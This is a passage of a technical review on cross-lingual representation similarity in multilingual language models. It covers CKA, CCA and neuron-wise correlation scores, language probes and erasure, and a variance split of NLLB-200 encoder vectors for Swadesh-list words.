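Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both results with cased mBERT on 10,000 XNLI examples pairing English with each of Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. Singh and colleagues had used a different pooling method and a different similarity score from Muller and colleagues, so Del and Fishel tried every combination of pooling and score.

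| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | diverge | converge | converge |
| Mean pooling | converge, weakly | converge | converge |

Languages diverge only when the start token and PWCCA come together, and changing either one removes the effect. (In their 2022 paper Del and Fishel blame the pooling in one passage and the score in another. Both are right.)

The table shows what caused the disagreement, but a count of five cells against one doesn't settle which pattern to believe. To find out, Del and Fishel examined the start token. In the first five layers, its average cosine similarity was close to 1 both for translations and for random sentence pairs. When they tested retrieval among 10,000 sentences, accuracy with the start token was almost zero in layers 0 to 4, and in later layers it was still about 30 points below mean pooling.

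The start token's input vector depends only on the token and its position, so it is identical for every sentence in every language. The vector gains information about the sentence layer by layer, and mBERT's training uses only the final layer's version, to judge whether two sentences were adjacent. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues found in the shallow layers therefore came from vectors that held almost no information about the sentence. Del and Fishel point out that two copies of a random matrix would also score 1 on all these measures.

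They then compared 28 languages in all 378 pairings, using mean pooling and CKA. In XLM-R, the languages were most similar at layer 7, and most pairs followed the same pattern. Hindi and Urdu were clear outliers, and Swahili and Thai were possible ones, so not all languages converge equally in the middle layers.

### A model on which CKA fails

Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found a model on which mean pooling with CKA fails, though the method had looked like the safe choice a year earlier.

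Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R's base model from scratch on 50 million sentences, drawn evenly from English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in normalisation, which rescales values in a network to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. Post-LN normalises after each block's shortcut connection, as the original transformer does. Pre-LN normalises before it, and Normformer does the same but adds further normalisation inside the block. Del and Fishel fine-tuned each version on English XNLI and tested it in English, French and Bulgarian, since XNLI does not include Estonian.

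| Version | English | French | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Pre-LN | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Normformer | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Zero-shot transfer was practically the same. They then computed CKA between English and the other languages at each layer before fine-tuning, using 10,000 mean-pooled translation pairs. Post-LN and Pre-LN scored fairly high at every layer. Normformer's score rose over layers 0 to 5, then fell to around zero at layer 6 and stayed there up to layer 12. Retraining Normformer from a different random start gave the same drop, and layers 6 to 11 remained near zero after fine-tuning.

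Del and Fishel searched for translations in the upper half of Normformer by cosine similarity and found the right French sentence among 10,000 more than half the time, compared with 0.01% by guessing. Accuracy declined only slightly with depth. PWCCA and SVCCA gave similarity scores of about 0.5 to 0.8 in the same layers, whereas CKA alone would suggest that these layers keep the languages apart.

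Del and Fishel suspect CKA's weighting by variance or its denominator but did not identify the cause. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) offer a possible mechanism in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They proved that if two sets of vectors are identical except for one vector that lies very far away in one of them, linear CKA between the sets drops towards a value of order $1/n$ for $n$ vectors, which is practically zero with 10,000 sentences. Moving a whole group of vectors has a similar effect, even if the same linear classifier still separates the groups with the same margin. If Normformer's upper layers contain a few extreme values, CKA would collapse, while SVCCA, which weights its directions equally, would fall less. This is conjecture, but it fits the scores.

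### Average neuron-wise correlation

Del and Fishel's objection to CCA and CKA goes beyond one bad case. Both were designed to compare different networks, where neuron 12 in one has no reason to match neuron 12 in the other. Two languages inside one model share their neurons. Zero-shot transfer depends on that, because a classifier trained on English attaches a weight to each particular neuron and applies the same weights to French. They therefore proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which correlates each neuron's values on the English sentences with its values on the translations:

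$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left|\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_i)\right|$$

ANC relies on the assumption that neurons correspond one to one across languages, so it cannot compare two separately trained models. It does show which neurons differ most between languages.

On Normformer, ANC rises and then falls, much as it does for the other two versions. In mBERT and XLM-R it peaks at about 0.7. Del and Fishel treated this agreement with Muller and colleagues' results as a check that ANC works. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the pattern, because a measure that showed a different pattern would have failed the check. The sentence search on Normformer is better evidence because it does not depend on these scores.

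The absolute value in the formula is also questionable. Del and Fishel justify it by arguing that the next layer can turn a negative correlation into a positive one with a negative weight. But the next layer applies that weight to English too. If a neuron is high for a sentence in English and low for its translation, flipping the sign leaves the two values just as far apart.

### A score of 1 with the languages fully apart

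CCA, CKA and ANC all begin by subtracting each language's column means, so a researcher who reports one of them has already chosen the language mean as the reference. Suppose every vector in $Y$ moves by the same vector $a$. With $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones and $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ for the operation that subtracts column means,

$$H(Y + \mathbf 1 a^{\top}) = HY + (H\mathbf 1)a^{\top} = HY$$

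because $H\mathbf 1 = 0$. The shift disappears before the comparison starts, however large it is.

We can extend the toy example to show this. Language A represents four words as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and language B represents them the same way except for one change at a time.

| Change in language B | CCA | CKA | ANC | Translations found by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
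| A third coordinate, 3 for A and −3 for B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| First coordinate stretched tenfold | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Quarter turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Half turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 |

(For the offset, CCA and ANC average over the two coordinates that vary within a language.)

With the offset, every score is 1 even though the sign of the third coordinate identifies the language without error, so a perfect score doesn't rule out perfectly separable languages. A constant difference between languages never lowers these scores. In mBERT, however, Libovický and colleagues' probe still identified the language of most sentences after centring, so part of the difference isn't constant and could lower them.

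The quarter turn is the case Del and Fishel worried about. It doesn't change the distances between words within each language, so CCA and CKA give 1, but a classifier trained on A's coordinates is useless for B, and ANC drops to 0. ANC misses the half turn as well. It takes the absolute value of each correlation, so it gives 1 even though every word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its opposite.

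Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) name the two properties in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They call two languages similar if their vectors have the same neighbourhood structure, and aligned if they encode shared information along the same coordinates. Only alignment lets a classifier trained on one language work on the other without refitting, and rotation-invariant scores cannot detect it.

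### Testing the scores themselves

In *ContraSim*, Rahamim and Belinkov (2023) tested how reliable similarity scores are, using a task with a known answer. They took batches of eight sentences in one language and checked whether each score rated the translated batch as more similar than ten other batches in the second language. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. In one version, the ten other batches were random. In a harder version, they were made up of the sentences whose vectors were most similar to the right answer. The tests used mBERT's start-token vectors for English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, and mean pooling gave similar trends.

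They also built a score called ContraSim. It passes the vectors through a small network, trained to place translations close together and other sentences far apart, and takes the average dot product. They trained the network on one language pair and tested the score on all the others. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score picked the translation.

| mBERT layer | CKA, random rivals | CKA, similar rivals | ContraSim, random rivals | ContraSim, similar rivals |
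|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 20.1 | 95.5 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 92.6 | 33.4 | 99.9 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 49.3 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| 8 | 89.3 | 56.1 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 12 | 86.4 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 |

When the alternatives are random batches, CKA seems to identify translations reliably, and its accuracy differs little between layers after the first few. When the alternatives are similar batches, it is right only about half the time at best, and its accuracy rises steeply from the bottom layers to the middle. Non-matching batches also mattered in training, as Rahamim and Belinkov found when they trained a network without them, only to raise the similarity of translations. With CKA as the score, the network did worse than plain CKA on similar batches at every layer. With a dot product as the score, it beat plain CKA in layers 1 to 4 and did worse from layer 5 up.

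ContraSim's near-perfect scores need careful interpretation because, like a probe, it measures what a trained network can extract. When Rahamim and Belinkov plotted mBERT's last-layer vectors for ten English and ten Arabic sentences, the points grouped by language. Translations sat together only after the vectors passed through ContraSim's network.

The comparison is also hard on CKA, because eight sentences are very few. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the usual way of computing CKA inflates scores in small samples. For two sets of pure noise, with variance spread evenly over $p$ neurons, the expected score is roughly

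$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 768 neurons, the floor is 0.07 for 10,000 sentences and 0.99 for eight. Real vectors concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the floor, but it can still be far from zero.

The same problem may affect larger studies. Holmström and colleagues computed CKA and ANC on 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages. Across their 21 generative models, CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73, and the bottom of that range includes OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text. ANC ranged from 0.34 to 0.68 and separated the model families much better. They trace the disagreement between the measures to anisotropy. If they used the usual estimator, sample size could be another cause, since pure noise in 4,096 neurons would score 0.80 on 1,012 sentences. A score like the 0.9997 that *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) gives for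 English and French in Mistral-7B is hard to interpret without the score for unrelated sentences. Zhou and colleagues did report that comparison, and translations scored higher than shuffled sentences at every layer.

### Why the middle layers

The rise and fall also appears in models other than mBERT. Del and Fishel found it with ANC in four sizes of XLM-R, from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and in five sizes of XGLM, a family of models that generate text. Holmström and colleagues found it in several newer generative families. Its strength depends on the languages. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found high ANC between languages with plenty of training text and lower ANC when one language had little. With a different neuron-based score, *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) found 0.84 for Italian and French but 0.29 for French and Panjabi.

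Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial languages. They generated these from tree-shaped grammars in which two languages share the upper rules, which represent meaning, but have different lower rules and vocabularies. A sentence and its translation therefore share the top of their trees. The best possible way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens seen so far to the shared levels, then back down to the next token. If successive layers carry out these steps in order, the early and late layers handle language-specific material and the middle layers hold what the languages share.

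They calculated the similarity profile such a network would have and compared it with the profiles of eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial data. Both the calculated and the trained profiles peaked in the middle layers, and the peak was lower when the grammars differed at more levels. OLMo-3-7B, tested on English and Polish, gave a similar curve. Their main score, Information Imbalance, measures how highly one language's nearest neighbours rank in the other's ordering from nearest to farthest. It is 0 for identical neighbourhoods and 1 for unrelated ones, so it has a built-in baseline.

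In the calculated network, the two languages use separate coordinates even at the levels they share, yet their similarity peaks in the middle layers. A peak in CKA or Information Imbalance is therefore not evidence that the languages use the same neurons. In the trained transformers, the languages did share coordinates when the training data contained enough sentences mixing the two.

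## Reading the language off the vector: subspaces and probes

CKA and related scores subtract each language's mean before comparing representations, so they cannot show what effect the means have. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) kept the means and tested how they affect the model's own word predictions.

### One subspace per language

Chang and colleagues ran web text in 88 languages through the base size of XLM-R, which has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. For each language and layer, they collected about 262,000 token vectors, without pooling them, and computed the mean, $\mu_A$. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the language's vectors vary most around that mean, and kept enough directions to cover a fixed share of the variance. They kept a median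 of 335 directions out of 768. Shares from 75% to 99% of the variance gave similar results. A mean and a set of directions define an affine subspace, a flat region that passes through the mean instead of the origin.

If this region holds what the model needs for the language, moving every vector to the nearest point in it should do little harm. For a vector $x$, that point is

$$\mathrm{Proj}_A(x) = V_A V_A^{\top}(x - \mu_A) + \mu_A$$

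where the columns of $V_A$ are the kept directions. Chang and colleagues made this replacement, let the rest of the model run, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts hidden words better. They did the same with the subspaces of other languages.

| Directions taken from | Subspace passes through | Perplexity on text in language A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's mean | slightly higher than in the unmodified model |
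| B | B's mean | much higher |
| B | A's mean | in the middle layers, only moderately higher than with A's own directions |

The third row shows that much of the damage came from the difference between the means, which accounts for most of it in the deeper layers. The second row alone would suggest that XLM-R gives each language its own structure.

They also compared the subspaces directly, using a distance that ignores the means. In layer 8, Spanish and Chinese were as far apart as a language's subspace is from a copy of itself rotated by two degrees. The same distance also corresponds to stretching or shrinking every axis by a factor of 1.53, which changes the variance along each axis by a factor of 2.3. The figure in degrees probably makes the languages look more alike than they are, because even a small rotation tilts high-variance directions partly into low-variance ones, which adds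 a lot to this distance.

### Language-sensitive and language-neutral axes

An axis is language-sensitive if a vector's position along it gives information about the language of the text. The line between the mean vectors of two languages, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, is an obvious candidate. To test it, Chang and colleagues shifted the vectors of language A by $\mu_B - \mu_A$ and checked which tokens XLM-R then predicted. They counted a token as part of a language's vocabulary if it made up at least one in a million tokens of that language's web text. They excluded 945 tokens, mostly punctuation and digits, that nearly all the languages share.

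Shifting alone raised the share of predictions from B's vocabulary, and so did projecting onto B's subspace. The strongest effect came from doing both:

$$x \;\mapsto\; V_B V_B^{\top}(x - \mu_A) + \mu_B$$

This takes the vector's deviation from its own language's mean, keeps the part that lies along B's directions, and adds it to B's mean. The share of predictions from B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from A's fell from 75% to 21%. These figures are averages over layers, modified one at a time, and they vary a lot between language pairs. The right baseline is the 10%, which comes from words the two vocabularies have in common, rather than the 5.4% expected from random guessing. The percentages also don't measure whether the predicted word is a good one.

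Projection does more than shift the mean, because representations in language A vary along some axes where those in language B hardly vary. Shifting the mean leaves A's variation along these axes in place, and it may act as noise in the model. This is one way languages can still differ after centring.

Chang and colleagues found language-sensitive axes without choosing pairs by using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for the axes that best separate labelled groups of vectors, in this case languages. The axes found in layer 8 gave nearly the same picture in layers 5 to 9. Later descriptions of this work vary. Mathewson, for example, describes an SVD of language-level and token-level means, but Chang and colleagues ran SVD on the token vectors of one language at a time and used LDA to find the axes.

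They also used LDA to find language-neutral axes, by pooling vectors from all languages and grouping them by token position or part of speech instead of language. Position was the easier case, since XLM-R adds the same position vector to its input in every language. Nothing in the input marks a word as a noun, but nouns, verbs and adjectives still separated along the same axes regardless of language, and those axes stayed fairly stable from layer 1 to layer 10.

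The evidence for neutrality is a set of plots, with no numerical score. A stricter test would fit the axes on some languages and check them on others. Chang and colleagues found that axes for different features were often at right angles, but noted that this is likely in any high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The study covers one model, and 52 of its 88 languages are Indo-European, which may make the subspaces look more alike than they would in a broader sample.

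### Probing for grammar

A probe can test for a property of a language as well as for the language itself. In *Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders*, Choenni and Shutova (2022) used 25 grammatical features, such as whether the object follows the verb and whether the language has a definite article. They took the features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database compiled by linguists, and labelled each sentence with the values for its language. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict each feature from mean-pooled sentence vectors.

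A probe trained and tested on the same languages could recognise the language and look up the answer. To prevent that, they trained the probe on one language from each of seven related pairs and tested it on the other. The pairs included Russian-Ukrainian, Czech-Polish and Hindi-Marathi, with 10,000 sentences per language. The encoders were mBERT, XLM-R and two that had learned from translations, LASER and XLM. As a baseline, they randomised the encoders' weights, after which the probe could only give the most common answer. The scores are macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight.

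| Feature | LASER | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of object and verb | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.999 | 0.462 |
| Definite articles | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.997 | 0.199 |
| Irregular stems by tense ("go", "went") | 0.456 | 0.940 | 0.646 | 0.978 | 0.400 |
| Order of subject and verb | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.449 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| Position of question particles | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.285 |

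The chance level differs by feature, so a score of 0.43 is poor for one and would be a clear success for another. In mBERT and XLM-R, the probes did about equally well at every layer. In LASER and XLM, they did best in the lowest layers and steadily worse in higher ones, which Choenni and Shutova attribute to training on translations.

The near-perfect scores for word order are weaker evidence than they look. Marathi is the only one of the seven test languages that puts the object before the verb, so a probe that always predicts the opposite order is right for 86% of sentences. That probe's macro-F1 is 0.462, which is the baseline. A probe can get everything right just by detecting that Marathi resembles Hindi more than it resembles the European languages. Three other features, including the choice between prepositions and postpositions, split the languages in the same way, so four of the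 25 results are effectively the same result.

A feature on which two relatives differ is more informative. Polish puts the possessor after the noun, while the database lists Czech as having no dominant order. On this feature, mBERT's probe was right for at least 96% of sentences in every other test language but for none in Polish, as would happen if the probe gave each language the label of its nearest relative. Choenni and Shutova also report counterexamples. For instance, LASER's probe was right about question particles for 86% of Spanish sentences, although the most similar training language has a different value for that feature. The probes therefore seem to pick up both grammar and family resemblance, and the study can't determine how much of each.

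### What random labels add

A baseline with random weights tests whether the trained encoder supplies the information, but not whether the probe memorises its training data, for example that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control is meant to detect this memorisation.

The random-label control has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a random-label task is a lookup table, which makes the task quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. Random-label accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so subtracting it from the real accuracy doesn't isolate what the probe contributes.

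Random word labels would not be a useful control for Choenni and Shutova's features, since each feature belongs to a whole language. A better control would invent features and give both languages in each pair the same random value. A probe that did as well on the invented features as on the real ones would be detecting relatedness between languages. They did not run this test, but they ran a relevant one.

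Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, trained probes on the original vectors and then subtracted a language mean from the test vectors. Subtracting a language's own mean brought accuracy down to chance. That may simply have happened because the vectors had moved away from the region the probe was trained on, so they also subtracted one language's mean from all the others. When they subtracted Bulgarian's mean, mBERT's probe for adjective-noun order lost 67 points of accuracy on average for languages that share Bulgarian's order and none for the rest. Subtracting Spanish's mean instead lowered accuracy for languages that share Spanish's order. When a probe had misclassified Spanish to begin with, as it did for the form of yes-or-no questions, the loss fell on languages with the value it had wrongly assigned to Spanish. The means evidently contain something that the probe treats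 as the feature, and related and unrelated languages share it.

### Language in every layer of a generative model

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six models that generate text. They trained one linear and one non-linear probe per layer to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart, so chance was 20%. According to the paper's text, accuracy was above 90% in every model after the input embeddings, and the two kinds of probe differed by less than a percentage point. The paper's table supports this for five models, with average accuracies from 92.9% to 96.2% and differences between probes of at most half a point. But in the same table, the linear probes for GPT-OSS-20B averaged 85.5% overall and only 71.6% on Chinese, and the non-linear probes did 4.5 points better overall.

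The similarity between the probes matters because a more flexible probe can learn more of the task itself, so its accuracy depends less on what the vector encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* found that linear probes for part of speech were more selective than non-linear probes of similar accuracy. At least in five of these models, a very simple probe can read the language from the vector.

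Kim and Lee also report that accuracy jumps by 76 points between the embeddings and the first layer, which they interpret as an early reorganisation of the space. The jump could instead come from their use of the vector of each sentence's last token. At the embedding stage, this vector depends only on that token, which may be a full stop or an end marker, and the rest of the sentence can't affect it until the first layer. Comparisons of mBERT's lower layers that used its start token were misleading for the same reason.

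The probes agree less well on which language a vector belongs to. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied two kinds of probe to the same vectors. One fits a cluster to each language's vectors and finds which cluster a new vector falls into. The other passes a vector from a middle layer straight to the model's output stage and identifies the language of the words that come out. On exam questions in many languages, the cluster method favoured the language of the question, while the output method gave much more weight to English. The two differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

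### Present, dominant, used

A probe can read the language at every layer without language dominating every layer. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, infer dominance from readability for Llama 3.2 1B. Their probe distinguished some 200 languages at every layer with a macro-F1 between 0.88 and 0.91, which is strong evidence that the information is present. To argue for dominance, they use 400,000 sentences that exist in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the layers they highlight, 98% or 99% of the sentences were closer to their own language's mean than to the other two.

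But the mean of 400,000 sentences has no particular content, so comparing a sentence with it can't show whether language outweighs meaning. In the toy example with offsets 3 and 2, every word is also closest to its own language's mean, yet its nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. To show that language outweighs meaning, a study has to compare a sentence's distance to its translation with its distance to an unrelated sentence in the same language.

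Testing whether the model also uses the information requires changing the vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the steps. After establishing that a property is present, the researcher removes it and checks whether the model gets worse at its task, and by more than when the same amount of random information is removed. Adding the property back should then restore performance. In the original work, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removing information about grammatical relations lowered word prediction by 87.0 points, while removing information about names of people and places lowered it by 10.8.

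A linear probe can identify a text's language almost perfectly even when that information makes almost no difference to the model's performance. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied two models that match images with captions. A linear probe identified which of 13 languages a caption was in with at least 99.7% accuracy. They then applied LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while removing the information a linear classifier could use to identify the language, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The table shows how often the models picked the right caption for an image in five languages with little training data, including Swahili and Bengali.

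| Model | Original | Language erased | Twelve random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2 | 44.1% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| SigLIP-2 | 21.7% | 21.6% | 21.8% |

The caption's language still affects these models' accuracy, though not through this signal. When Han and colleagues replaced the caption's summary vector, three layers before the end, with the one from the English version, accuracy rose to 73.4% and 66.6%. Using the vector from an unrelated English caption lowered accuracy to 7.7% and 5.2%.

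Results for one task don't necessarily hold for others. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), erasing language identity from a version of the E5 encoder changed the score by less than 0.01 on over half of 28 translation-finding tasks, but raised it from 0.283 to 0.500 on another. In XLM-R, the shifted word predictions show that the language means affect the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses steering to make the same case for generative models.

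### Two encoders on different scales

Bohra and Bohra (2026), in *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?*, directly compare what a probe measures with what a distance measures. They machine-translated 20,000 English product listings from Amazon into Spanish and Japanese, then encoded all three versions with the retriever multilingual-e5-large (E5) and with LaBSE, which was trained on translation pairs to place translations close together.

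| | E5 | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for language (chance 33.3%) | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| Cosine distance, English to Spanish | 0.081 | 0.145 |
| Cosine distance, English to Japanese | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| Average cosine similarity of random pairs | 0.754 | 0.321 |

The probe is less accurate on LaBSE, even though LaBSE's translations are further apart. This is possible because a probe can use even a slight difference between languages if it is consistent. If the toy's offsets were 3 and 2.9, a probe would still be right every time, although "water" in the two languages would have a cosine of 0.9999. If each translation instead moved in a different direction, the distances could be large, but the probe would have little consistent difference to use.

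Raw distances in E5 and LaBSE are on different scales, however. Random pairs have an average distance of 0.246 in E5 (1 − 0.754) and 0.679 in LaBSE. Dividing the translation distances by these figures reverses the order of the two models. Using a lightly reworded English version of each listing as the baseline instead restores the original order.

| Translation distance relative to | E5, Spanish | LaBSE, Spanish | E5, Japanese | LaBSE, Japanese |
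|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 33% | 21% | 46% | 24% |
| Reworded English | 7.4 times | 13.7 times | 10.3 times | 15.6 times |

Random pairs are a better baseline than rewordings for comparing encoders. The rewording only reorders sentences and swaps in a few synonyms, and it moves the vectors by only about 0.011 in both encoders. Dividing by such a small number exaggerates any difference, and the number gives little indication of how widely each encoder spreads its vectors. Bohra and Bohra also measured the overlap between a listing's ten nearest neighbours and those of its translation, which doesn't depend on scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, LaBSE was barely ahead for Spanish (0.43 against 0.41) and somewhat further ahead for Japanese (0.39 against 0.33). This is the same order as with the random-pair baseline, but it suggests a smaller gap. All these distances also include errors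 from the machine translation, which cut off long listings.

The interpretation of their main experiment depends heavily on the choice of random control. They compressed E5's vectors into short product codes, and 98.1% of Spanish translations got a different code from the English original. Moving the English vector equally far towards another real product changed the code almost as often, in 97.6% of cases. Moving it equally far in a random direction changed the code in only 75.6% of cases, which makes differences of language look especially disruptive, but a random direction mostly leads to places where no product's vector lies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) guards against this problem in generative models by comparing language subspaces with the directions of greatest variance, fitted without language labels, as well as with random directions.

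## One word in 135 languages: the NLLB-200 encoder with and without a sentence frame

The studies so far drew different conclusions from the same texts by changing the comparison. Changing the text can also change the conclusion. Mathewson gave the NLLB-200 encoder the same words alone and inside a short sentence, and the share of variation that depends on language was almost seven times as large for the words alone.

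The encoder is part of Meta's NLLB-200, which translates between 200 languages. A decoder writes the translation from the encoder's vectors. NLLB-200 trained only on translation pairs, whereas mBERT never saw a pair marked as such. Mathewson used the 600-million-parameter version, which was trained to imitate a much larger model. Its encoder has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers.

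The words are translations of 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, which the linguist Morris Swadesh drew up for comparing languages. The list covers body parts, natural phenomena, kin, common actions and pronouns, which most languages have their own words for. Mathewson collected translations in 135 languages and prepared two inputs for each, the bare word and the word in the English frame "I saw a {word} near the river." The framed Swahili input for "water", for example, is "I saw a maji near the river." NLLB-200 adds a source-language tag to the start of both inputs. Mathewson then averaged the last-layer vectors of only the word's own tokens.

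### Splitting the variance

The analysis uses the additive model from the start of the report, which splits a word's vector $e_{c,\ell}$ into the global mean $\bar{e}$, a concept part $\mu_c$, a language offset $\lambda_\ell$ and a remainder $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$. Estimating the parts takes only averages. The concept part $\mu_c$ is the average of the concept's vectors over all languages minus the global mean, and $\lambda_\ell$ is the language mean minus the global mean. Since the concept parts sum to zero, and so do the offsets, the cross terms vanish and the squared lengths add up. With $C = 101$ concepts and $L = 135$ languages,

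$$\sum_{c,\ell}\|e_{c,\ell}-\bar e\|^2 \;=\; L\sum_c\|\mu_c\|^2 \;+\; C\sum_\ell\|\lambda_\ell\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{c,\ell}\|\varepsilon_{c,\ell}\|^2$$

Dividing each term on the right by the left side gives its share of the variance.

| Share of variance | Bare word | In the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

A share also needs a baseline, because the averages of random vectors differ slightly by chance. A full 101-by-135 table has 13,634 degrees of freedom, 134 of them for language, so random vectors would give language a share of about 1.0%. Language's 3.8% share with the sentence frame is therefore small but probably real.

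The abstract of the same revision gives language shares of 45.7% for bare words and 13.7% in the frame, while the body gives 25.7% and 3.8%. The abstract doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures the frame removes most of the language share, but whether language or concept is the larger part of a bare word's vector depends on which set is used.

The remainder also contains structure. Mathewson compared the remainders of related concepts, such as "man" and "woman", within each language. Their average cosine was 0.23 for bare words and 0.17 in the frame, compared with about 0 for unrelated concepts. When a language shifts "man" in a way the additive model can't account for, it tends to shift "woman" in the same direction. Centring cannot remove this language-specific structure, so the 25.7% undercounts what depends on the language.

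### Why the frame is not neutral

A fixed frame gives every word the same surroundings, but self-attention mixes those surroundings into the word's own vector at every layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) measured this mixing in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. They wrote each token's new vector as a sum of contributions from all the tokens in the layer below, scored each contribution by how close it lies to the sum, and multiplied the scores through the layers. In M2M-100, an earlier multilingual translation model that also has twelve encoder layers, they estimated that a little over 47% of a token's final vector came from the token itself and the rest came from the other tokens in the sentence.

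That figure depends on the method. Ferrando and colleagues mention earlier work on a different encoder that put the token's own contribution at around 10%, although a simple classifier could still identify the token from its final vector 93% of the time. By either estimate, a large part of the vector for "maji" in the frame comes from "saw", "near" and "river", which are identical in all 135 inputs.

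The frame must suppress the language part of the vectors in particular, because language variance was 57% as large as concept variance for bare words and 6% as large in the frame. Dilution alone can't produce this change. If each framed vector were a fixed mixture of the bare word's vector and a constant frame vector, the constant would go into the global mean, and the mixing would shrink the concept part, the language offset and the remainder by the same factor, leaving all three shares unchanged.

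The language tag may explain this. A bare word has almost nothing to attend to except the tag, so its context depends on the language. In the frame, most of the context comes from six English words that are the same every time. If this is right, part of the 25.7% comes from the tag and has little to do with how the encoder represents the word. Running the same word under two different tags would test this.

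Another reason to doubt bare words as a reference is that models rarely see them. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) put words into the sentence "This is a ___." because BERT might handle lone words badly. The resulting vectors matched human judgments about compound words better than bare-word vectors did, but much less well than vectors from real sentences.

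Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested the choice of input on a larger scale. They trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of English words, including how concrete a word is and how pleasant people find it. Each word appeared alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word ___?", and in 50 sentences from the web, whose vectors they averaged. They scored each probe by its selectivity, with shuffled property values as the control. Adding context improved the score for every property, by a median of 0.112, and the 50 real sentences did better than the fixed question. The choice of input changed the results about as much as the choice of model. Scores also peaked in later layers for bare words than for words in context.

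The frame also creates a problem that English-only studies avoid. In English, "I saw a stone near the river." is an ordinary sentence, but for the other 134 languages the input switches language in the middle. The frame also suits only nouns, while the list includes pronouns and verbs, which produce odd inputs such as "I saw a we near the river." In the March version of the paper, pronouns and function words had the scores that changed most between the two inputs.

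So neither 25.7% nor 3.8% is the language share of NLLB-200's encoder in general. Encoding the word alone leaves the most room for language differences to appear and may exaggerate them, while the shared frame removes much of the language signal before it is measured. Mathewson recommends averaging over parallel sentences written in each language. That would be closer to normal use, but the surrounding words would then differ between languages, which would presumably bring back some of the language signal.

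### The distance ratio

The other main measure compares two average distances, where distance is one minus the cosine:

$$R = \frac{\text{average distance between different concepts}}{\text{average distance between translations of one concept}}$$

A higher $R$ means that words group more by meaning. Without centring, $R$ was 1.15 for bare words and 2.25 for words in the frame. Subtracting each language's mean raised these values to 2.46 and 2.69. The gap between the two inputs was much smaller after centring, as one would expect if the frame had already removed most of the offsets.

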